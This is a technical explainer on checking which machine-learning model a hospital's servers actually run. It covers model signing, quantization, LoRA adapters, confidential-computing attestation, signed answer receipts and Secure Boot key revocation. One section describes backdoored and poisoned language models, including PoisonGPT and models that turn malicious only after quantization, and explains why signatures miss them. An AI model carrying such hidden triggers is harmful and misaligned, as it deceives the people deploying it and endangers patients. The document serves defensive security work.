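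In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe similar work at Intel Labs. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs and connected them to PyTorch, a common framework for running models. They say the time to check a 100 GB model falls "from minutes to seconds", but they give no timed result for a named model and GPU. They also claim a time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Their figure for the link between host and GPU implies that moving a gigabyte takes 31 milliseconds, so the claim could hold only for data already in GPU memory.

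Some of the security benefits also depend on future hardware. The paper lists GPU hashing and PyTorch integration as available now, but attesting the check in hardware and protecting it from tampering will require Intel's TDX Connect, which is meant to extend a confidential virtual machine's protection to an accelerator.

The hospital can already avoid most of the delay by hashing during the download. A tree digest also differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so GPU hashing helps only if the publisher signed a manifest made with the same tree and block size.

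### How a check can let the wrong model through

Kliukovkin found that publishers sign models, but that enforcement on the serving side is still manual. A sample program in Spoczynski and Melara's paper computes the model's digest and marks the model as verified, but checks signatures only if the user has supplied keys, so it can mark a model as verified without checking a signature. It then opens the file a second time to load it, so the file could change between the check and the load. The sample is an outline, not a finished product, but a buyer should look for the same mistakes in a supplier's loader.

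Kliukovkin has proposed automatic signature checks for KServe, an open-source system for serving models. In "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if its signature is missing, the trust service is unreachable or the checking program crashes. An attacker with access to storage could therefore stop the service by deleting a signature, a trade-off Kliukovkin accepts. The hospital could limit the damage by keeping a checked copy of the model on separate storage. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the problem is reported, which is useful while staff are introducing the checks but doesn't protect patients.

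The component that downloads the model also has to check it, because a cluster may approve a new server process based on a web address, and someone may replace the files at that address before the cluster downloads them.

**The checker accepts the wrong signer.** Google (2023) argued for signing models by citing PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name one letter different from the real publisher's. Anyone can sign such a model under their own identity, so the hospital has to specify the exact identity it expects and, with Sigstore, the login provider that vouches for that identity.

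An attacker who controls the hospital's storage could still pass a signer check by substituting an older signed version of the model, as in firmware rollback, or a different model from the same publisher. The policy should therefore also name the model and version, or give the approved root digest.

**The check skips some files.** IBM's instructions exclude `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which a version-control program uses and the model doesn't need. An administrator who gets tired of failed checks might also exclude every template or code file. The check would then pass, but the attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning* would work again. The hospital should treat the list of exclusions as part of its security policy and require approval to change it.

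**Internal copies can lose their link to the original.** The hospital's engineers might verify a model, repackage it for their own storage and discard the publisher's signature. Nobody could then show that the copy on the servers came from the version the hospital approved. The engineers should keep the original signature, sign the new package with the hospital's key and include the original root digest in the signed record. If the system keeps a list of models that have passed verification, it should identify them by digest rather than by address, because the files at an address can change.

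**Loading a model file can run code.** Python's pickle format, which many older models use, stores instructions for rebuilding objects. These can include commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. A signature shows who supplied the commands but doesn't establish that they are safe. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a check that blocks unsafe formats, scans files for embedded code and quarantines models whose evidence is incomplete. They haven't yet reported how well it works.

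The safetensors format avoids this problem for the weights by storing them as plain numerical data. The folder may still contain a Python file that the serving software runs, so the hospital should also turn off custom model code or review it line by line.

### Signatures on quantized models

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a model needs less memory. At four bits per weight, the hospital's model would take about 35 GB, plus some scaling values, instead of 140 GB. Quantization changes every weight file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches.

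Whoever quantizes the model can sign the result, but that signature proves only who made the file, not that it came from the publisher's weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether outsiders could check this by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. They examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the collections, but none of the 198 recorded enough about the software build for an outsider to repeat the conversion reliably.

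The build matters because of rounding. A common method divides the weights into blocks and looks for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. Some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scales are almost equally good, this small rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored weights.

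Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting removed the difference between the two types of processor in their main test, with no measurable loss of quality. When they also supplied the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight published files from four collections bit for bit on one type of processor. They couldn't recreate the calibration file, which records how important each weight is. Using their own version changed 141 of the 335 parts of one model, so anyone repeating the conversion needs the original.

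The check before loading has to require an exact match, because an approximate one can miss harmful changes. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the stored values for one word, and a model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Using statistical tests, they couldn't distinguish these changes from ordinary rounding differences, but an exact comparison would have revealed them.

The hospital can avoid relying on a stranger's conversion by quantizing the verified 16-bit weights itself. It should do this on two separately managed machines with the same software and settings, then compare the digests of the two results. If they match, it can sign a record of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the software build and the result.

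### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example on the hospital's own discharge letters. It changes the weights, so the new model needs a new signature from whoever did the training. CoSAI recommends linking this signature to the original so later users can trace the model's history. Unlike quantization, fine-tuning is hard for an outsider to repeat exactly, so the link is only as trustworthy as the people and machines that did the training.

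An adapter is easier to overlook, because it changes the model's behavior without changing its original files. In a common method called LoRA, the server replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* contain 262,144 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. The publisher's signature on *W* remains valid whatever *B* and *A* contain.

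The hospital therefore needs a single signed record containing the root digest of the base model, the digest of the adapter and the settings for combining them. If the model and adapter were signed separately, someone could attach an approved adapter to the wrong base model. The serving software should also refuse to add an adapter after start-up unless it has checked the new combination.

### Backdoors that were there before signing

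A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. If someone trains one into the model before the publisher signs it, the signature will still be valid and the digests will match on all 200 servers. Tan and colleagues say integrity checks alone can't rule this out, and Google says the assurance from model signing depends on the training infrastructure not being compromised.

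Signing early reduces the opportunity for tampering. If the training system signs the model as soon as training ends, an employee can't alter it before publication without invalidating the signature. Early signing doesn't help if an attacker poisoned the training data or controlled the training system.

Liu and Tsai cite research on models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization. The person who quantizes such a model may be honest, and repeating the conversion will produce an identical malicious file. If the hospital tests the 16-bit model but serves a four-bit version, it could miss the backdoor. It should run its safety and accuracy tests on the exact files it plans to serve and record their root digest with the results.

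Those tests may still miss a rare trigger. If someone discovers the backdoor later, the signed records will help the hospital find every server that loaded the model and every version derived from it.

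## Proving which model is loaded and answering

Neither the firmware evidence from server 112 nor the publisher's signature shows that the signed files are in the accelerators' memory. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from confidential virtual machines, points out that attestation normally records a machine's state at start-up, before the server reads the model's weights (140 GB on server 112).

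There are four ways to close this gap. In each, measured code on the host checks, identifies or decrypts the weights before sending them to the accelerators.

| Method | What happens to the wrong weights | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested loader | The loader refuses them | The loader and the serving software |
| Block-checked volume | Linux refuses to read them | The Linux kernel and its start-up settings |
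| Digest added to the measurements | The server may load them, but the verifier sees the wrong digest | The code that computes the digest |
| Key release after attestation | The server may still load them if they aren't encrypted | The key service and its administrators |

All four also rely on the chip makers' keys, and on confidential-computing mode to stop the host's administrators from editing the weights in accelerator memory afterward.

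### A loader that carries the approved digests

CORDE, a system that Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, presented in November, runs a 32-billion-parameter model on an H100 inside a confidential virtual machine. Its main purpose is to record any user data that leaves the machine, but it also has an attested loader:

1. The provider builds a container image, a package of programs and files, that includes the approved model version and the digest of each model file.
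2. The virtual machine's attestation covers the image's digest, its start-up commands and the storage attached to it.
3. At start-up, a program in the image checks the GPU's attestation and confirms that the GPU is in confidential-computing mode.
4. The loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with the approved digests.
5. If everything matches, the serving program, vLLM, may load the model.

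A user only has to check the virtual machine's attestation, because the approved image won't start vLLM unless the GPU passes. To run another model, the provider would have to change the digests in the image, which would change the attestation. The hospital would therefore need a new reference value for every model update.

The virtual machine doesn't protect data on an outside disk, so a malicious host could swap the model files after the loader checks them but before vLLM reads them. The loader can prevent this by keeping the checked copy in the virtual machine's encrypted memory, but the hospital's model would take up 140 GB of it.

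### A volume that Linux checks block by block

Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool puts the model in a read-only disk image and uses dm-verity, a Linux feature, to check every read. It hashes each 4 KB block of the image, packs the 32-byte digests into new blocks, 128 to a block, and repeats this until one block is left.

The hospital's model would have 34.2 million blocks of data, with 267,029 blocks of digests above them, then 2,087, then 17, then one. The digest of that last block is the 32-byte root hash. The blocks of digests take up 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size, the same share that Tinfoil measured. vLLM can run unmodified, and if it tries to read a block that doesn't match the tree, the read fails.

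The attestation also has to cover the root hash. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a configuration file that contains the root hash. The kernel's start-up settings contain the digest of that file, and the processor measures those settings. Changing one weight would therefore require a different root hash, configuration file and measurement.

If the host swaps the disk after start-up, Linux detects the change because it checks each block against the root hash as it reads it. But the root hash identifies a disk image, so it won't match the digest of the publisher's manifest. To check that the image was built from the publisher's files, the hospital can verify the publisher's signature on the original files, build an image from them with Modelwrap and compare the root hashes. Tinfoil designed the build so that the same files always produce the same image.

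### Adding the model's digest to the measurements

An attested loader and a block-checked volume both need the approved digest before the server starts. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server instead hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the digest to its attestation evidence. It can put the digest in a data field of the attestation report, in an extend-only register or in the IMA log. The verifier trusts this digest because it has already checked the server's code.

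This suits a server that switches between models, because the software's measurement stays the same and only the model's digest changes. It doesn't stop the wrong model from loading, so the patient-record system has to wait for the verifier's approval before it sends any records. The server must also hash the same bytes it sends to the accelerators and repeat the measurement whenever it loads another model.

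The hospital could do something similar without confidential virtual machines by having its loader extend a TPM register with the model's digest. Other privileged programs could extend the register with the approved digest, so the verifier would also need evidence that only approved software had run.

### Releasing the key only after attestation

A publisher can encrypt its weights and give the key only to servers that pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes the exchange:

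1. The server copies the encrypted weights into its protected environment.
2. The environment creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation.
3. An outside key service checks the attestation against its policy.
4. The service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The environment recovers the key and decrypts the weights.

*Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* of NVIDIA's reference architecture gives these jobs to separate components. A verifier judges the evidence, a key broker releases the key, and a separate store holds the encrypted model. The broker must log every release and refusal with the key, the request and the policy version. The hospital could use this log to list the servers that received the key for model M.

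The exchange gives more assurance to the publisher than to the hospital. The publisher learns that an approved server requested M, but that server could still run an unencrypted model N unless its measured software prevents this. The hospital should therefore combine key release with one of the other three methods.

The security of the weights also depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a cloud provider's own key service the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the publisher's own machine avoids that risk, but the publisher then has to secure the network connection and write software that checks attestations correctly. The key service can also run inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it, but some environments have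 no permanent storage for the key.

The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a high-risk model. If the hospital's publisher did this, a power cut could leave all 200 servers unable to restart until someone brought the key service online.

Under NVIDIA's architecture, the model provider also controls the software inside the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not cover malicious software from that provider, compromised key administrators, side channels or physical attacks. The hospital's administrators can't look inside the virtual machine while it processes patient records. They should therefore ask for the software's source code, or an independent audit of it, before they install it.

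### Tying a remote connection to the attested server

A machine between the patient-record system and server 112 could pass on the server's genuine attestation but substitute its own encryption key. It could then read every record. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for confidential inference, prevents this by including the server's public key in the attestation.

The server creates a key pair at start-up and keeps the private key inside its confidential virtual machine. Its attestation includes SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key). The client checks the verifier's signature, compares the attested claims with its policy, and recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key it received. If the key was substituted, the hashes don't match and the client stops before sending anything.

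The hospital shouldn't copy the prototype's policy, which accepts processors whose security status is "OutOfDate". The claims that the client checks don't include a digest of the weights, so an attested connection identifies the machine, but one of the four methods above is still needed to establish which model it's running.

### Signed receipts for individual answers

If a doctor disputes a three-month-old medication summary, the hospital may need to show which model wrote it. A receipt is a signed record of one answer. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model's weights once per run, then signs a record of each input and output along with that hash.

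A provider's signature alone doesn't prove which model answered. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. If the provider can use the signing key on any machine, it can run model N and sign receipts for model M. The attested server should therefore create the signing key and keep it inside the protected environment.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a client that checks a receipt's signature using a key from the accepted attestation. The client also compares the receipt with its own copy of the request and hashes the bytes it received. It then checks the length and confirms that the answer is complete, which matters when the answer is streamed.

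Some customers reach a model through an intermediary that adds instructions to the request or edits the answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes a receipt format in which intermediaries sign records of these changes, so the customer can trace the final answer back to the model's original output. AEX assumes that the customer trusts the signers, so its guarantee does not hold if they are untrustworthy.

The hospital should add a random value to each request before hashing it for a receipt. Otherwise, someone with access to the receipts could guess a short question about a patient, hash it and look for a match.

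A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private data, would remove the need to trust the chip maker. But the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes about 71 to 93 times as long as eight H100s take to process the prompt. It also proves the computation of a fixed-point or integer version of the model, whose arithmetic differs from the deployed model's. Attested hardware is therefore the practical choice for the hospital.

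### Public logs of software releases

Customers also need a way to find out what the measured software does. Apple publishes the server software for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from Apple devices, in a transparency log. A transparency log is a public record that the operator can add to, and readers can detect any change to existing entries. According to *OpenPcc*, outsiders can inspect Apple's software but can't rebuild it, because Apple has published only part of the source code and build process.

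OpenPcc's design requires the provider to publish the source code and build settings for everything inside the protected environment, so that an outsider can rebuild the software and confirm that it produces the attested measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every build step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, building the container and packaging the final image. If only the compiled program is reproducible, someone could add malicious code during packaging.

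If clients accept only measurements that appear in the log, a provider can't give one customer altered software without publishing a record of it. Somebody still has to read the log and examine the releases. A dishonest log operator might also show different versions of the log to different readers. Shiina and colleagues suggest guarding against this by having readers compare their copies or by using independent witnesses. Tinfoil uses Sigstore's public log, which Tinfoil doesn't control.

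### Proof from small devices

A wearable heart monitor doesn't have enough memory to run a confidential virtual machine. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers in such devices. The system produces a proof of execution, which links a result to one complete run of particular code.

The microcontroller has a small secure area and a larger normal area. The model runs in the normal area, where there is more memory:

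1. The secure area checks the code and model against digests recorded at installation, and decrypts any private weights.
2. The user sends a signed request with a counter value, so that nobody can reuse an old request.
3. The secure area switches off interrupts, the signals that let other software break in, and starts the code. The code reads the sensor itself and runs the model.
4. If the code finishes, the secure area signs a record of the code, the model's identifier, the counter, the request and the result.

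Malware elsewhere on the device therefore can't substitute a false sensor reading or result. The verifier doesn't need to see the reading, which may be private.

On a test board, the system added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to a run, which implies that a run takes about 1.2 seconds. Other software can't interrupt a run, which could be a problem if the device has to sound an alarm. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to cause errors. Such attacks could be possible on a heart monitor that a patient takes home, where nobody supervises it.

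*Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* (2024) proposes a simpler scheme with two signed attestation tokens. The chip's standard token covers the device, and a second token, signed with a different key, covers the model and the application. The manufacturer's secure component doesn't have to change when the model does. The verifier should check that both tokens contain its nonce and that their keys belong to the same device. The second token identifies the installed model but, unlike a proof of execution, doesn't link that model to a particular result.

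### Tying a test score to a model's digest

Attestation can also show that a published test score belongs to the model that a server is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the model's owner and the auditor don't have to share their files with each other. Each sends encrypted files to a protected environment, which runs the auditor's tests on the owner's model. The environment then signs a record containing the score and digests of the model, test code and test data, and publishes the record in a log.

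When a user later sends a request, another protected environment checks that its model has the digest in that record. It returns a signed statement linking the model, score, request and answer.

The prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, quantized to four bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. The GPU version also had a different context size, so quantization may not explain the whole gap.

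The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran only on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches its CPU run without a protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as five times.

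They also suggest that an owner could audit a quantized model and use the result as an approximate score for the original. The hospital shouldn't accept this, because it needs a score for the exact files its servers load. It should also ask for a description of the tests, since a genuine score on an easy test proves little.

*Attestable Audit*, a separate proposal despite its name, would run the tests on a confidential GPU. In June, Tinfoil (2026) described a collaboration with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on testing private models this way. The auditor receives the results but not the weights.

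### What can change while the digest stays the same

Two servers with identical weights can give different answers. A model scores each possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. With scores *z* and a setting called temperature, *T*, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the model is choosing between "10" and "100" milligrams, with scores of 2 and 0, and "10" is correct.

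| Temperature | Chance of "10" | Chance of "100" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the wrong dose about 15 times as likely, with no change to the model's files.

The hospital should have these items measured at start-up or recorded in each receipt:

| Item | How it can change the answers | Where to record it |
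|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds standing instructions to every request | Start-up measurement if fixed; otherwise each receipt |
| Adapter | Changes the effective weights | One digest for the base model, adapter and combination settings |
| Serving settings | Can shorten the context or reduce the weights' precision during loading | Start-up measurement |
| Sampling settings | Change which token the software picks | Each receipt |
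| Router | Can send the request to another model | The router's own attestation, and the model digest in each receipt |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Add text that the model uses | Each receipt, if the hospital needs to reconstruct answers |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) covers the base model and its adapter with one digest and includes the system prompt in the proof for each answer. Bicakci's grant-review system hashes the system prompt and scoring rules with each application. In CORDE, the attestation covers the start-up commands, where administrators usually put vLLM's settings.

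Other users' requests can also affect an answer, because a server processes several requests together and the mix can slightly change the rounding. CORDE turns on a vLLM option that prevents this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which the client's signed request fixes the software container, GPU type, driver, sampling rules and random seed. Running the request again under the same conditions gives exactly the same output, so another party can check a disputed answer this way.

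Tinfoil's attested router contains a fixed list that links each model's name to a software repository, and clients can verify that list. But the router looks up each repository's latest release. A new release could change the weights without changing the router's measurement, so a hospital that has approved one version should also check the release number and measurement that the router reports.

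If the hospital can afford only some of this, it should start with the system prompt, adapter, serving settings and router. It can specify the sampling settings in its own requests, as long as the measured server doesn't override them.

### Measured overheads

Confidential-computing mode causes most of the ongoing overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without it on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with some standard configurations. Across the hospital's 200 servers, a 3% loss equals the throughput of six servers, and a 40% loss equals that of 80.

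The difference depends largely on how the software submits work to the GPU. Each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the server has to encrypt the command. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole step and submitted it as one unit, the time increased only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

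NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300 had similar results. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the measured throughput losses range from 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

| Step | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loading from a block-checked volume | About 80% longer on a fast drive; no cost after loading | Tinfoil |
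| Attesting the processor and GPU | 2.03 seconds each time | *OpenPcc* |
| Client's checks of the result | 1.53 milliseconds | *OpenPcc* |
| Time to the first token, with confidential mode and an attested connection | 6.73% longer (median) | *OpenPcc* |

Attestation adds little time per request if many requests share one result. Spread over 1,000 requests, OpenPcc's 2.03 seconds and the client's checks add about 3.6 milliseconds to each request. Attesting an individual application as well adds about 1% to the time needed to attest the processor and GPU, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

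Confidential mode also limits copying from the host to about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so sending 140 GB to one B200 takes about 14 seconds. Splitting the model across all eight GPUs could reduce this to about two seconds if the storage is fast enough. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or virtual machine start-up, so the hospital should time a complete restart on one of its own servers before deciding how many spares it needs.

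## Keeping keys, certificates and revocation lists valid for the device's life

Suppose all 200 servers passed every check on delivery and nobody has altered them since. Three years later, they still start, attest and answer requests, but their protection may be much weaker. Researchers may have found a flaw in a boot program that the servers still accept. A signing key may have leaked, or a certificate may have expired and stopped new security updates from reaching the machines. The servers show no error in any of these cases, and they may still match their reference values, because those values also date from delivery.

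### The 2026 expiry of Microsoft's certificates

Most servers come with Microsoft's certificates in their Secure Boot settings, even if they will only ever run Linux. The original set dates from 2011, and all of it expired in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the dates and replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it was for | 2023 replacement |
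|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | June 24, 2026 | Signing changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | June 27, 2026 | Signing other companies' boot loaders and option ROMs | Microsoft UEFI CA and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | October 19, 2026 | Signing the Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA |

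An option ROM is add-in card firmware that runs while the server starts. Because option ROMs now have their own certificate, an owner can accept a card's firmware without also accepting every boot loader that Microsoft signs for other companies.

Servers with only the 2011 certificates still start, because UEFI firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature, according to *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. Anything Microsoft signed before the deadline still works, but Microsoft now signs new boot programs and new forbidden lists only with its 2023 keys, and servers without the matching certificates reject them. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), such a machine keeps installing ordinary Windows updates but can't receive revocations or fixes for the early stages of start-up.

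Linux depends on these certificates through a small program called a shim. Microsoft signs the shim, which contains the Linux distributor's own certificate. The server's firmware checks the shim, the shim checks the main boot loader (usually GRUB 2), and GRUB checks the kernel. The distributor therefore needs Microsoft's signature for each new shim, but not for a new kernel.

Suppose server 112 has only the 2011 certificates, and researchers find a flaw in an old shim. The distributor has already fixed the flaw in its current version, and Microsoft adds the old one to the revocation list. Server 112 can't install the new list because it lacks the certificate for the 2023 key that signed the list. An attacker with administrator access could then copy the old shim onto the server's disk and use it to start an altered operating system, and the server would still report that Secure Boot was on.

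### What it meant for Linux servers

The effect depends on the distributor. According to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*, the shim it released on June 10 for Intel and AMD servers is signed with both the 2011 and 2023 certificates, so it starts on a machine that has either one. Arm servers need the 2023 certificate because Red Hat's Arm shim has only the newer signature. The double signature gives owners more time, but Red Hat can't repeat it for later shims because Microsoft no longer signs with the 2011 key.

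Ubuntu users have less time. Canonical warns that from the fourth quarter of 2026 or later, a machine without the 2023 certificate may be unable to install any updates, including ones unrelated to start-up. One of the hospital's servers could then miss a fix for a flaw in its network software. AlmaLinux (2026), which maintains another Linux distribution, told its users in July that they didn't have to do anything right away but should check that their machines were ready for future shims.

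Each virtual machine also has its own Secure Boot settings, copied from a template at creation. One created in 2022 can therefore lack the 2023 certificates even if its host has them. Canonical couldn't sign a change to the key-exchange keys on its own virtual machines, because it had deliberately discarded the platform key's private half when it made the template. Instead, it added code to the virtual machines' firmware that inserts the 2023 certificates at the next restart.

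Some network cards also have their own settings. NVIDIA's BlueField cards run a small Linux system, and *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* says their key store includes a Microsoft certificate so that they can start Ubuntu. If each of the hospital's servers has two BlueField cards and one virtual machine, the group has 800 key stores to check, including the hosts' own.

It is less clear whether the accelerators need changes. In a Microsoft question session in February, an administrator was still waiting for NVIDIA to say whether its GPUs did. Another participant answered that old option ROMs would keep working because nobody planned to revoke their certificate. This fits how the firmware checks signatures, but the hospital should get an answer from NVIDIA about the cards it uses.

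### Servers left behind

Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) says that many server models built since 2024, and almost all those released in 2025, already had the new Secure Boot certificates. Whether older models get them depends on the maker. Dell said in September 2025 that its 17th-generation PowerEdge servers already had them and that it planned BIOS updates for the 14th, 15th and 16th generations by the end of the year. The 12th and 13th generations would not get an update because Dell no longer supports them.

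Microsoft can't update those older servers on its own, because the server maker usually holds the platform key. If the maker no longer supports the server, there may be nobody to sign the change, unless the firmware lets owners enrol their own platform key.

Supported servers don't necessarily update themselves either. Windows PCs can receive the certificates through monthly updates, but on Windows Server an administrator has to start the process, according to *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (RoySasabe, 2026). One commenter on the article, the only IT worker for six servers and 106 computers, suggested that turning Secure Boot off might be the best option. Microsoft advises against this. Cisco describes servers with Secure Boot off as unaffected by the expiry, which is true only because they don't check the signatures at all.

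On Linux, the open-source tool fwupd can install the new certificates and forbidden lists. It has delivered more than 10 million forbidden-list updates, with a success rate above 99%. A 1% failure rate would still mean two failures among the hospital's 200 servers. An update can fail because the firmware's variable storage is too full. In the forum thread *Update secure boot certificates doesn't work, because not enough efivarfs space*, an ASUS laptop needed 30.7 kB to update its forbidden list but had only 8.6 kB free.

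Resetting the firmware can also undo a certificate update. The firmware has an active set of certificates and a set of factory defaults, and an operating-system update may change only the active set. A reset can then bring back the old defaults, and a boot loader with only a 2023 signature won't start. Dell therefore tells owners to avoid such resets, and its BIOS updates include the new certificates. A server maker's confirmation that a machine "has the 2023 certificates" should cover both sets.

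Owners who missed the deadlines can still make the change. A Microsoft employee confirmed in May that the procedure stays the same after the old certificates expire. The hospital should do it before the next serious boot flaw is found, because it will then need the new forbidden list quickly.

### BootHole, BlackLotus and the forgotten shims

As with firmware rollback, an attacker can install an old, validly signed copy of a flawed boot program, so each machine remains exposed until its revocation list blocks that copy.

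BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2 that Eclypsium announced in 2020, showed how much space revocation can take. GRUB reads an unsigned configuration file, and text too long for the memory set aside for it could let an attacker run code before the operating system started. Linux distributors had signed many vulnerable copies. According to figures from Red Hat's developers, quoted in ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026), the response added three certificates and 150 digests to the forbidden list. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that a machine typically has for revocations, so three such events would nearly fill that space.

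Developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes versions instead of individual files. Each boot program has a security generation number, and the shim stores a minimum for each type of program. If the minimum for GRUB is 4, the shim won't load any GRUB numbered 3 or lower, no matter how many distributors have signed their own copies. This minimum works like a rollback counter, except that it's kept in rewritable storage instead of fuses.

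BlackLotus, malware that ESET analyzed in 2023, exploited the delay between fixing a flaw and revoking the vulnerable software. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in the Windows boot manager in January 2022 but hadn't yet added the vulnerable copies to Secure Boot's forbidden list. BlackLotus installed one of those copies, so it could bypass Secure Boot even on a fully updated Windows 11 computer. Revoking old boot managers is slow because recovery disks and installation media use them too. ESET expects Microsoft to add the whole 2011 Windows certificate to the list soon.

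ESET found a similar problem this year in 11 old shims that Microsoft had signed. They came from products such as Linux distributions and PC diagnostic tools, but an attacker could use them on any machine that trusted the 2011 certificate for third-party software. One shim, from Oracle Linux, accepted an old copy of GRUB that had a command for loading an unsigned kernel. The attacker only had to copy the files and run the command, without exploiting a memory error. SBAT didn't help because these shims predated it and ignored its minimum versions.

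ESET reported the shims on February 16, and Microsoft revoked them 113 days later, on June 9. The 2011 key-exchange certificate expired 15 days later. Further revocations are likely, because shims signed before 2017 had no public review, and ESET says nobody can reliably tell how many are still trusted.

A forbidden list can also cause an outage. In August 2024, a Microsoft update raised the SBAT minimum on some computers with both Windows and Linux installed, and Linux no longer started on them because their shims were too old. Red Hat says some HP and Fujitsu machines failed to start after a certificate update, so standalone updates are now blocked on those platforms until the owner installs newer firmware. The hospital therefore needs to replace its boot programs, including those on its recovery disks, before it installs a list that forbids the old ones.

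An installed revocation list may not have taken effect. In a June vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, Sarvepalli (2026) tells administrators to install the list and verify on affected systems that it took effect.

### Test keys and stolen keys

A forbidden list doesn't protect a device if an attacker can sign changes to the list. In 2024, the firmware security company Binarly announced PKfail, a flaw that affected nearly 900 device models, including some servers. The manufacturers had shipped these devices with sample platform keys from American Megatrends instead of creating their own. Some of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one of these keys had leaked on the internet.

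Someone with that private key and administrator access to an affected machine can sign a new key-exchange key, use it to change the allowed list, and start any software. Secure Boot remains on, and every signature is valid. The first affected firmware that Binarly found dated from 2012, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about 12 years.

The hospital can check each server for a test key with the Linux command `mokutil --pk`, which prints the platform key's certificate. It should reject any certificate containing "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP", and ask the maker about a certificate that names a different company. A firmware update can usually replace a test platform key with a proper one, because the platform key is stored in rewritable storage.

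In 2023, a ransomware group published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, in which Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks the first firmware that the main processor runs, using a maker's key whose digest is stored in fuses. Because a fuse can't change back, MSI couldn't replace the old key's digest with a new one. Anyone with the right leaked key can therefore sign firmware that an affected machine will accept for as long as the machine exists.

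The owner of a Jetson Orin can switch to a spare key if someone stored one at set-up. If the only accepted key leaks, the owner has to replace the chip or the board that contains it.

Until then, a verifier that requires the approved digest will still reject malicious firmware signed with the stolen key, as long as the attacker can't alter the component that measures the firmware. The hospital could also restrict who can write to the firmware's storage, but this won't stop someone who can open the server.

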